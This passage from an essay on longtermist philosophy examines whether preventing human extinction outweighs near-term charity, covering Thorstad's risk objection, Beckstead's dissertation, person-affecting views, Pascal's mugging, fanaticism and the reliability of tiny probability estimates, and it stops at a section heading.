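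*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the movement's forum, challenges the assumption that anyone knows the rate of risk. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. At a tenth of that rate, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 37 per cent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18 per cent. Over long periods, the lower rate accounts for nearly all of the expected future, even if it is no more likely to be correct.

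The reply also argues that some dangers do not recur. It borrows Cotton-Barratt's idea of a transition risk, a danger humanity faces while passing from one condition to another. Superintelligent AI might be dangerous mainly when it arrives, whereas nuclear weapons threaten us for as long as they exist. The reply suggests a 5 or 10 per cent probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and it quotes Beckstead's view that a very high or very low estimate of its chance of lasting a billion years would be overconfident.

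The table shows how much each assumption changes what the donor's £1 million has to achieve. Every row except the first uses Bostrom's population of a billion.

| Assumption | Expected lives that depend on surviving this century | Cut in this century's risk worth 300 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seven billion people now alive count | 7 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20% risk in every century | 5 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
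| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | 8 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5% chance of a billion safe years after this century | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Certainty of a billion safe years after this century | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A 5 per cent chance of lasting safety is enough to restore most of Bostrom's argument. The donor then needs to cut the risk by 20 times more than his figures imply, compared with two million times more under constant risk. But 5 per cent is a bold guess, and when a reader asked why it should not be 0.5 or 50, the reply's writer offered only a subjective judgement. Thorstad calculates that even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years requires the risk to stay below about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than many researchers' estimates for this century. Still, at 0.5 per cent the necessary cut is just 6 × 10⁻¹², and it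 comes near the constant-risk figure only if the donor is almost certain that humanity will never become safe. Thorstad has not given grounds for that much confidence, but he has shown that the value of preventing extinction depends heavily on a probability that Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single body able to manage the remaining risks. Thorstad also set this possibility aside, because he thought it raised too many questions to settle in one paper.

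## Whether possible future people count

Utilitarians readily accept Bostrom's arithmetic because they judge an outcome by its total happiness, and a happy life adds to that total whoever lives it. Many other people think that we should make people happy, but that creating more happy people is morally neutral. If they are right, nearly all the lives in Bostrom's calculation don't count, and a donor at the time had to consider only the seven billion people then alive.

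*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead's doctoral dissertation (2013), was the group's fullest attempt to separate Bostrom's conclusion from utilitarianism. Its thesis was that doing what is best for our descendants' long-run path matters most in expectation. This concerned only how good the consequences are for the world, and Beckstead left open what the living owe to later generations and how much they must sacrifice for them. He did not have great confidence in the thesis, but he thought it could well be true and that most thoughtful people took it less seriously than they should.

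### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Humanity, or some valuable successor to it, may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would shape its future, in expectation, "in not-ridiculously-small ways". Making the future one millionth better is enough.
4. If the future is worth that much and we can shape it to that extent, then shaping it well matters most.

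In support of the first premise, Beckstead put the chance of humanity lasting another billion years at 1 per cent or more, to avoid overconfidence. If it lasts that long, he allowed a 1 per cent chance that it settles other star systems and survives for 100 trillion years. Together, these give a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 trillion years, or 10 billion years in expectation. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would therefore gain 10,000 years, or 100 centuries, while making the present century go twice as well would gain the equivalent of one century. Thorstad's objection about continuing risk applies to both 1 per cent guesses.

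The second premise relies on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. Beckstead divided history into long periods, gave each a value and added the values up. This requires four assumptions. Additionality holds that a period in which people lead good lives is better than an empty one. Period Independence holds that the value a period adds does not depend on what happens in other periods, and Temporal Impartiality holds that it does not depend on when the period comes. Risk Neutrality holds that a gamble is worth its expected value.

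He defended Temporal Impartiality with an example from Parfit. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, the injury is just as bad if it happens in 110 years as in ten. An economist who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would have to treat the later injury as less than a hundredth as bad.

Beckstead argued for Period Independence by imagining world leaders who decide to build an asteroid deflection system, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that an earlier civilisation, now out of reach, planted life on Earth, and that vast numbers of its people had wonderful lives. If good lives count for less once there have been enough of them, the leaders now have less reason to build the system. Beckstead thought it unreasonable for ancient history to make any difference to their decision.

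These assumptions leave open what makes a period good, so a reader can count equality, knowledge or justice as well as happiness. Total utilitarians have to accept what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Beckstead's readers can reject it by holding, for example, that barely good lives add no value. His assumptions therefore leave out much of utilitarianism, but they keep the claim that makes the future so valuable, which is that if two futures go equally well and one lasts ten times as long, it is worth ten times as much.

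### Changing the path

Beckstead asked readers to picture the world's trajectory as a set of graphs of wealth, happiness, technology and so on over time. Curing a blind child has an immediate benefit, and it may also move the world along its existing trajectory slightly faster. A trajectory change alters the graphs themselves. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would soon have done so, so he mainly sped things up. The particular group of men who wrote the United States Constitution changed the trajectory, because the document could easily have come out differently and is now hard to amend.

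Beckstead did not adopt maxipok because he thought a lasting improvement in values or institutions might be so much easier to achieve than preventing extinction that it would do more good per pound.

Beckstead also distinguished targeted attempts to shape the future, such as deflecting an asteroid, from broad ones, such as improving education for talented young people. Research on AI safety is clearly targeted. Beckstead thought nobody knew which kind was best. Most charity misses its largest opportunity if the best attempts are targeted, but if they are broad, ordinary good works may be close to the best option, even though few people do them to shape the future.

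One of his examples challenged the case for global poverty in another way. Workers in rich countries produce and innovate more, so saving a life there may have larger indirect effects on other people over the long run. He had come to think it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important, other things being equal. He was comparing the effects on everyone else, and did not claim that the people saved mattered more in themselves. Other things are not equal for a donor, who can save many more lives in a poor country with the same money.

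Beckstead's dissertation was more cautious about ranking causes than he had planned. His proposal for it, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, suggested that reducing existential risk was probably the most urgent global priority, ahead of the world's most cost-effective health programmes in developing countries. The finished dissertation still gives reducing existential risk far more weight than the immediate benefits of aid, but it does not claim that the practical options for reducing risk beat the practical options for aid once ripple effects are included.

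### Lives that never begin

People who hold a person-affecting view can reject Additionality by arguing that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. A person who never exists is not worse off for it, because, as Broome put it, there is "no her" for it to be worse for. So creating a happy person, or trillions of them, does not in itself make the outcome better. On this view, extinction is bad only for those who are alive when it happens.

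The argument also applies to people whose lives would be miserable. Beckstead used Parfit's example of a child who would live for a few years in pain that no treatment could wholly relieve. If non-existence cannot be worse for a person, it cannot be better for one either, so creating this child would not make the outcome worse. Hardly anyone can believe this, so defenders usually adopt an asymmetry, holding that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good.

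Beckstead could find no theoretical support for the asymmetry. One possible defense is that a miserable child is a victim who can complain of having been born, while a happy child who is never born has no complaint. But a happy child who is born is a beneficiary, while a miserable child who is never born is not, and Beckstead saw no reason to count victims but not beneficiaries.

Beckstead objected mainly to what the asymmetry implies in particular cases. In one case he devised, a woman who might have a child has two options. Under the first, the child has a 99.99 per cent chance of a rich and flourishing life and a 0.01 per cent chance of a life not worth living. Under the second, the child will certainly have a neutral life, neither good nor bad. If a happy life counts for nothing, the first option offers only a small chance of harm, and the woman should choose the second. He thought the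 first option was obviously much better.

A defender could reply that the woman should judge the child's prospects as a whole, and that these are excellent. Beckstead answered by changing the case so that a different child would be born in each possible outcome. No single child then has excellent prospects, but the first option still seems better.

Extinction raises worse problems for person-affecting views. Suppose everyone freely decides to have no children, and this makes everyone alive slightly better off. A strict person-affecting view, which gives no weight to people who might never exist, offers no reason to regret the end of humanity. With the asymmetry added, it can even favour extinction. If nearly everyone in the future will have an excellent life but a few will have a disease that makes life not worth living, on this view only those few count, so an empty world is better.

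Some people take a moderate position and count the happiness of possible people at a discount. At 5 per cent of full weight, a child with a 95 per cent chance of a life worth 100 and a 5 per cent chance of a life worth −100 has the expected value:

**(0.95 × 100 × 0.05) − (0.05 × 100) = −0.25**

So it would be bad to have the child, which Beckstead again found hard to believe. A higher weight avoids this, but then the discount does little to stop future people from outweighing present ones. Even at 1 per cent, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count as 10¹⁴, or about 14,000 times the number of people then alive. The present would matter more only if the weight fell below about one in 1.4 million. This defence depends on a long future, however. Under Thorstad's constant risk of 20 per cent a century, five billion future lives depend on surviving this century. At a weight of 1 per cent, they count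 as 50 million, far fewer than the number of people alive today.

None of this will move a reader who accepts a strict view and its consequences, including that a painless, voluntary extinction would be no loss, and her position is consistent. Muehlhauser reports that Beckstead himself thought that, of the views about "extra" people he considered, only a strict one could plausibly defeat his conclusion.

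One objection to counting possible people fully involves a philanthropist who can either restore sight to ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The children would have sight and everything else in life, so if possible people count fully, paying the couples seems to do more good. Beckstead admitted that this conclusion was hard to accept, but he thought the alternatives were harder to accept.

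In another chapter he had argued that moral intuitions are much less reliable than most philosophers hope. This made it harder for him to refute a theory by showing that its results feel wrong, so he compared the theories over a wide range of cases rather than one or two. But he chose the cases himself, and he left out some rival views, including the view that it is indeterminate whether adding a happy person is good or neutral.

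### What the public read

In August 2013, Beckstead, Singer and Wage presented the argument to general readers in *Preventing human extinction*. Matt Wage had commented on the dissertation. Singer's name was notable because his arguments had done much to start the work on global poverty. The three wrote as "we" throughout and recorded no disagreement among themselves.

They granted that extinction would probably mean painful deaths for billions of people, but thought the loss of all future generations was much worse. They asked readers to imagine that the Toba supervolcano had killed our ancestors when it erupted about 70,000 years ago. The deaths at the time, they argued, would have been trivial compared with losing the roughly 100 billion people who have lived since.

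In the essay, Beckstead and colleagues described the person-affecting view and then rejected it. They argued that if being born can harm a person but never benefit her, having children is always wrong, because every child might suffer and nothing could make up for that risk. They acknowledged that Arthur Schopenhauer and the South African philosopher David Benatar had accepted this conclusion. One reader was unpersuaded and commented that future generations have nothing to lose, while living creatures have everything to lose.

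The authors offered this reader no separate argument beyond the billions of deaths, but one can be made. Counting only the seven billion people then alive, the donor's £1 million had to cut the risk of extinction by about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to match the health charities. If £10 billion of research cuts the risk by one percentage point, as in the earlier hypothetical, each £1 million saves 7,000 present lives in expectation, some 23 times as many as the health charities. A donor who counts only present people could therefore put preventing extinction first, provided the research is that effective and the catastrophe would otherwise come soon. By 2100, most of the seven billion will have died of other causes.

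Beckstead and colleagues asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should rank above helping the poor, but set the question aside. They listed "dangerous future technologies" alongside engineered diseases, nuclear war and extreme climate change, but did not mention AI by name.

80,000 Hours introduced the argument to people choosing careers in *How important are future generations?*, which presented the dissertation as important new research by a trustee of the organisation's parent charity. The post used a similar example, in which an asteroid ended civilisation in Roman times, when about 100 million people were alive. The organisation called the importance of the far future partly a value judgement on which people could reasonably disagree. It listed the person-affecting view among the objections and referred readers to the dissertation for replies that it found "reasonably compelling".

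80,000 Hours thought that if Beckstead was right, it was very unclear which cause was best, and that the most important next step was more research on comparing causes. This was a reasonable reading of his dissertation, and also a convenient one for an organisation that did such research itself. 80,000 Hours did not conclude that its readers should work on extinction or AI. It attributed the preference for targeted work against extinction to Bostrom and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It promised to point out which causes looked good for the far future and which looked good by ordinary standards, and to let its members decide how much weight to give each.

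### The argument from conservation

In 2014 Beckstead tried to avoid the dispute about possible people. Critics often complained that the case for the long-term future depended on esoteric moral philosophy, so Beckstead offered a "relatively atheoretical argument" based on conserving resources.

Beckstead's argument starts from another of Parfit's cases. A community can conserve certain resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people will live slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The choice also affects when people conceive children, and so which people are born. Those who live in the bad centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved, and their lives are still worth living. Using up the resources therefore makes none of them worse off. Yet the community clearly ought to conserve. Beckstead inferred that the quality of future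 lives matters even when improving it benefits no particular person, whatever theory correctly explains why.

He then added what he called the Principle of Scale: other things being equal, ensuring a better life for *N* future people is *N* times as good as ensuring it for one. If an overwhelming number of people will live in the future, and we can act now to improve their lives, doing so matters overwhelmingly more than any short-term benefit.

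The analogy extends a judgment about a few centuries to millions of years, and a judgment about a familiar kind of harm to an unknown one. A community that uses up its resources has some idea of what its descendants will lack, but nobody in 2014 could say with any confidence what would improve life a million years later. Beckstead described the assumptions about numbers and influence as the most questionable steps, and admitted to some hand-waving in combining them with the principle.

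Beckstead had no argument that the principle holds for enormous numbers, but it matched his intuition and Holden Karnofsky's. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had said he would happily pay a dollar for a 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* was. But he required the probability to be robust, and said he would refuse the same dollar to a stranger in the street who merely claimed to be able to save *N* lives. Beckstead's post set questions of robustness aside. Karnofsky's intuition therefore supports multiplying by the number of people once there is good evidence of an effect, and donors lacked such evidence for the far future.

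Beckstead also said that the argument might give no weight to preventing extinction, because if humanity dies out, there are no later people whose lives go worse. He was defending other trajectory changes. One of his examples came from the researcher Paul Christiano, who had suggested that advanced machine intelligence might lead to lasting inequality in resources.

When the Global Priorities Project version appeared on the movement's forum, a reader commented that the most likely "extinction" was replacement by AI systems, which would build their own civilisation, and that work on AI was therefore a way of changing the direction of the future. A reply, apparently from Beckstead, broadly agreed. He had recently recommended in a talk that people think of AI as a source of lasting technological and cultural lock-in, rather than as a global catastrophic risk. A donor with a person-affecting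 view could use the conservation argument to oppose AI that leaves people living under bad conditions for a million years, but she could still count only the deaths of the living if AI killed everyone.

### Strong longtermism and other reasons to survive

MacAskill later developed the position with Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, under the name strong longtermism. It holds that the far-future effects of many of our choices matter more than anything else about them. According to *Paper summary*, a digest of their case, they estimated that spending $250 billion on stronger healthcare systems would cut the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by about one in 2.2 million. They relied on the work by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that Thorstad later criticised. If 10²⁴ future people are expected, each $100 would save around 200 million lives, compared with 0.025 for the best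 charities focused on the near term.

The table keeps their estimate of the programme's effect and changes only the number of lives that depend on survival.

| Lives that depend on humanity's survival | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (Greaves and MacAskill) | About 200 million |
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom's estimate for the Earth alone) | About 2 |
| 8 × 10⁹ (present people only) | About 0.0000015 |

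If only present people count, the best near-term charities save about 17,000 times as many lives for the same money. The gap is somewhat misleading, because better healthcare would also save people from pandemics that stop short of extinction. Even so, the programme's ranking depends on whether possible future people count. The £10 billion research programme beat the health charities on present lives alone only because the example assumed it was vastly more effective.

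Some reasons to prevent extinction also do not depend on counting future lives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts the value of adding many flourishing lives with the value of conserving good things that already exist, possibly including humanity. Someone might regret a voluntary extinction for the second reason, much as she would regret the loss of an ancient forest. Beckstead's case would then show that extinction is bad, but not that it gets worse in proportion to the number of people who never live.

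In his proposal, Beckstead had considered a related explanation, that we value future generations because they will carry on our culture and ideals. He objected that people can take comfort in the thought of intelligent life elsewhere, even if life on Earth dies out. This suggests that they value more than their own culture, and perhaps more than humanity. But a person can be glad that somebody will survive somewhere without thinking that a million inhabited planets would be a million times better than one. A donor who values survival this way has a reason to protect humanity, but she cannot work out how much to spend on it by multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by a small probability.

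## Whether tiny probabilities should decide

Some people counted future lives in full but still disliked what the arithmetic implied. The donor with £1 million could save about 300 lives through health charities. Suppose she could instead buy a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake. That chance is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, so by this arithmetic she ought to buy it. But if she does, she will almost certainly achieve nothing, and 300 people she could have saved will die. Her doubt is whether multiplying is the right way to decide when the probability is so small.

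### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, described the problem on a blog in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, in which the victim is Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes betting on God worthwhile.

The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger will bring him 100 livres tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money in the wallet, which seems to make the deal worthwhile. Pascal reasonably replies that the mugger is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100.

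The mugger next offers happiness. Pascal values happy days without limit, so that 2,000 of them are twice as good as 1,000. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magic that can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion. He puts the chance that the man has these powers and will also keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant, at one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Ten livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 10¹⁸ days:

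**10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days**

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to agree to a single probability for every promise. He had lowered the probability as the promised number of livres grew, and he could have done the same with the happy days. But to refuse a promise of 10¹⁰⁰ days on these grounds, he would have to put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and it is hard to see what could make anyone that sure.

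A sequel, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, connects the story to extinction. The mugger now cites research papers, which Pascal checks online, and arrives at 10¹⁶ future lives, the figure Bostrom uses in his own argument for reducing existential risk.

### The devil's tickets

Two chapters of Beckstead's dissertation show that abandoning expected value when probabilities become small enough creates serious problems. He imagines that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten times as many years that is very slightly less likely to work, and then keeps making similar offers.

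Beckstead multiplied the chance by 0.9999 at each trade and mistakenly put the chance after 10,000 trades at about one in 20,000, when it is about 37 per cent. The case works with the numbers in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023), where the first ticket is certain to work and each trade multiplies the chance by 0.999. That paper is based on one of the chapters, and Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, has credited its main ideas to Beckstead.

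| Trades made | Happy years promised | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | Just under 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | About 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so a person who goes by expected years always accepts the next trade, and she dies that night holding a ticket for an unimaginably long life.

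There are only three ways to respond. A person who thinks the last ticket is the best is a fanatic. Fanaticism is the view that, however good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of some much better finite outcome is preferable, no matter how tiny the chance. Beckstead called this recklessness and used the word fanaticism for a similar view about infinite goods. A person who refuses one of the trades is timid, because at some point she thinks no increase in the payoff could make up for a slight fall in its probability. The third response is to approve of every trade but deny that the last ticket beats the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

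Beckstead's own case for the far future leads to the first response. He assumed that each good period of history adds its full value however many came before, so there is no limit to how good the future could be. This assumption makes anyone who maximises expected value a fanatic. For any outcome she could have for certain, there is another more than a trillion times as good, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of that other outcome is better. Beckstead acknowledged that trying to prevent extinction might seem like choosing the devil's last ticket.

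### What it costs to refuse

The obvious way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose that ten trillion happy years come close to the ceiling, and that a timid person must choose between two deals, each decided by a coin toss. The first gives ten trillion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. She has to choose the first deal, because this close to the ceiling the extra happy years matter less to her than the second hour of misery.

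A limit on how bad an outcome can be is even harder to accept. If ten trillion people suffering for a year is already close to that limit, someone who accepts it should let 10⁸⁰ people suffer rather than ten trillion if a coin lands heads, so that one person gets two enjoyable days rather than one if it lands tails.

Beckstead and Thomas add an argument that does not depend on a ceiling. Suppose a raffle offers a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might hold that no number of lives could make up for lowering the chance to 9.9 per cent. Suppose the prize is then changed so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that in 1 per cent of wins a fault occurs and only 999 are saved. This is surely an improvement. A second change raises the usual prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the number saved after a fault to 998. After a thousand such changes, a fault means that nobody is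 saved, and the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. The timid person has to say that at least one of the changes was not an improvement, though each multiplied the usual prize by ten and saved only one fewer life after a fault.

Timidity also makes distant events matter to present choices, which Beckstead had already found unreasonable in his asteroid example. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe may already be near the ceiling. If a donor adopts a ceiling to defend her gifts to malaria charities, it may then make those gifts trivial too.

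Giving up transitivity avoids these results but leaves a person ranking her options in a circle. In theory, someone could charge her a little for each exchange around the circle until she ran out of money. Beckstead replied that people do have such preferences, but nobody exploits them this way because they notice what is happening and stop trading. He found the position unsatisfying, though he thought his arguments could reasonably make a reader more confident in it.

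A donor who is unsure which response is right can still end up a fanatic. Suppose she gives a small probability to a theory on which value has no limit, and weighs all her moral theories by expected value. Beckstead proved that her overall ranking will nearly always have no limit on value either, so she will rank options as a fanatic would, even though she thinks fanaticism is probably false.

### Infinite value and Beckstead's advice

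Beckstead was more troubled by infinite value. Suppose a fanatic can have *n* happy years for certain. For any probability *p*, she would trade them for a chance *p* of some larger finite number of years, *k*. A chance *p* of living for ever is better still, so she prefers any chance of living for ever, however small, to any finite life.

Assigning zero probability to infinite value doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who really did so would bet her life savings against a penny that physicists, futurists and religious believers are all wrong about it. But Beckstead thought the problem might make little practical difference for now. If infinite value is possible, our descendants will be far better placed to achieve it, so the best we can do is help them survive and flourish. He compared this to someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants people to have them one day.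 It would be pointless for that person to draft designs, but teaching or defending science might help. This argument would fail for a distant civilisation that had to choose between building a utopia and searching forever, with almost no hope, for a source of infinite value.

Beckstead found no consistent theory he could accept, so he advised readers to use inconsistent principles "tastefully". When the outcomes are finite, they should go by expected value, with no upper limit on how much value counts. They should assume that whatever is best for the far future is also best in terms of infinite value. If that assumption fails, they should be timid in weighing infinite possibilities against finite ones. He pointed out that physicists used Bohr's model of the atom for more than a decade knowing that it was inconsistent, and that mathematicians kept using Cantor's set theory after finding contradictions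 in it. In both cases people knew roughly where the theory could be trusted.

The comparison with Bohr's model is weaker than it looks. Experiments showed physicists where the model worked, but nothing comparable shows a donor which long shots are worth taking. She has to rely on her sense of which results are plausible, and Beckstead had argued earlier in the dissertation that such judgements are unreliable. His advice also doesn't help the donor with £1 million. Because 10¹⁶ lives is a finite number, it still tells her to go by expected value and take the one-in-a-trillion chance. Beckstead wrote that he was not deeply disturbed by long shots of this kind. He described the drawbacks of the alternatives, but gave readers who were disturbed no reason to be less so.

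### Accepting fanaticism and rejecting it

Wilkinson (2022) accepts the conclusion in *In defense of fanaticism*. He argues that a person who avoids fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs, and must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Her rankings will also depend on remote events that her choice cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. She will often have to refuse to rank two gambles even though she knows how she would rank them if she learned more. Wilkinson finds fanaticism "highly plausible" compared with these consequences.

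Harris's *Summary*, a short account of Wilkinson's paper, illustrates this with a donor who has £1,500. She could pay for mosquito nets, which would probably save a life. Or she could support a charity that hopes to preserve valuable life indefinitely in computer simulations of brains, which is probably physically impossible. If the second charity has the higher expected value, a fanatic supports it. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, a post on the movement's forum, MacAskill and Greaves regard objections to fanaticism as among the strongest against strong longtermism, and they cite Wilkinson in one of their replies.

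On the other side, the philosophers Smith (2014) and Monton (2019) defend ignoring probabilities below some threshold, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The rule would allow Pascal to keep his wallet and the donor to buy nets. Beckstead and Thomas object that the rule gives different results depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold. But those ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and a person who lists them separately will ignore them all.

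As a repair, Beckstead and Thomas suggest setting aside only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This removes the problem of description, but they think it still leads to an especially implausible kind of timidity.

A threshold also causes trouble when many people contribute to the same result. Suppose that 10,000 donors each give £1 million to the earlier hypothetical £10 billion research programme, so that each cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. If they all ignore probabilities below one in 100,000, none of them gives, and they miss the chance to cut the risk by one in a hundred, which every one of them would have thought worth doing. So donors need to apply the threshold to the whole programme rather than to each gift. Petra Kosonen goes further, arguing that the case for the far future can survive even if people discount small probabilities (*Summary: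 Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*).

### Whether to believe a tiny probability

The discussion so far has taken the probabilities as given. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked when anyone should believe a very small probability. All three were at the Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal published the paper in 2010.

Suppose that a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake. Let *X* stand for the catastrophe, *A* for the argument being sound and ¬*A* for its being unsound. Then:

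**P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) × P(¬*A*)**

Here P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report. Suppose that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and that if so the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Then:

**P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶**

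The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess, judging by a statistical model of medical research that Ord and colleagues cite. The model suggests that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all received as much scrutiny as the best journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because of a reaction they had neglected, involving one form of lithium.

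The paper's main example was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Physicists had answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Earth and Moon are still here. A collider at Brookhaven in the United States had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in this argument. Observers can only live on planets that have survived, so they would see the same evidence even if such collisions were dangerous and they had been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the physicists' conclusion was right even though their argument for it had been inadequate.

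According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told an audience at the Future of Humanity Institute that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the argument for that figure is unsound, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, the risk is 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times the original figure.

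This reasoning can seem to support Pascal's mugger, who also argued from the fact that everyone is fallible. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that dropping a pencil would be unsafe because no argument can completely rule out that it would end the world. They replied that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could do this, so holding on to it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. Pascal could similarly reply that, for all he knows, some other stranger will reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet.

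AI is different because Bostrom and others had described how a capable system with badly chosen goals could be dangerous. Suppose an expert in 2012 had a plausible argument that the risk was one in a billion. Forecasts about future technology are much less reliable than particle physics, so we might give the argument a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, and catastrophe a 1 per cent chance if it is unsound. The risk is then about one in a thousand, so a donor should not dismiss AI on the basis of the expert's estimate. But the same calculation also lowers extremely high estimates, and it hardly changes moderate ones.

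The same caution applies to estimates of how much a donation achieves. If the hypothetical £10 billion programme works as described, £1 million cuts the risk by one in a million. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that this account is right, and that otherwise the money has no effect on average. The expected cut falls to 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that if the account is wrong, the research does slight harm and raises the risk by 10⁻⁸:

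**(0.01 × 10⁻⁶) − (0.99 × 10⁻⁸) = 10⁻¹⁰**

Nearly all of the benefit has disappeared, and if the harm were twice as large, the donation would do more harm than good. A mistake in an estimate of near-zero risk can only mean that the risk is higher, because a probability cannot fall below zero, whereas a donation can have a negative effect. Doubting the expert who dismisses AI risk is therefore a good reason to take the risk seriously, but not to think that a particular donation will reduce it.

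### The chance of catastrophe and the donor's share

Many people who worried about AI thought none of this applied to them, because they put the risk at several per cent or more. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise dismisses Pascal's mugging as irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a correct answer to people who call the danger too improbable to discuss. Someone who believes a bridge has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing can want it repaired without relying on an unusual theory of probability.

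But a donor's decision depends on how much she can change the risk, and her effect may be minute even if the risk is large. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent and her £1 million lowers it to 4.9999 per cent, her gift has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the movement's forum, answers that this is no stranger than voting. One vote very rarely decides an election, yet few people think that a voter who hopes to influence the result is a victim of Pascal's mugging.

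The comparison works if many small contributions add up to something likely to matter. In the hypothetical programme they do, since 10,000 donors together cut the risk by one percentage point. But a donor's chance could also be one in a million because the research rests on an idea that has only a one-in-a-million chance of being any use, though it would prevent the catastrophe if it were. Ten thousand donors would then have much the same chance of success as one, and their position would be much closer to Pascal's than to a voter's. A donor could agree that AI had a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity and still not know which situation she was in.

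## Why AI rather than other existential risks

A donor could accept everything Bostrom and Beckstead argued about the value of the future and still have no idea which danger to work on. Suppose that a gift to AI research would cut the chance of extinction by Δ*p*₁, and that the same gift would cut it by Δ*p*₂ if it went to work on engineered plagues. The AI research does more good if:

***V* × Δ*p*₁ > *V* × Δ*p*₂**

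*V*, the value of the future, appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. The choice is the same whether 10¹⁶ lives are at stake or seven billion. Axiology can justify ranking extinction far above other disasters, but it gives no reason to prefer one way of preventing extinction to another.

To rank AI above other existential risks, the Oxford group needed to know how likely each catastrophe was and how much anyone could do about it. Their evidence on likelihood came mostly from asking people for estimates.

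### The 2008 conference

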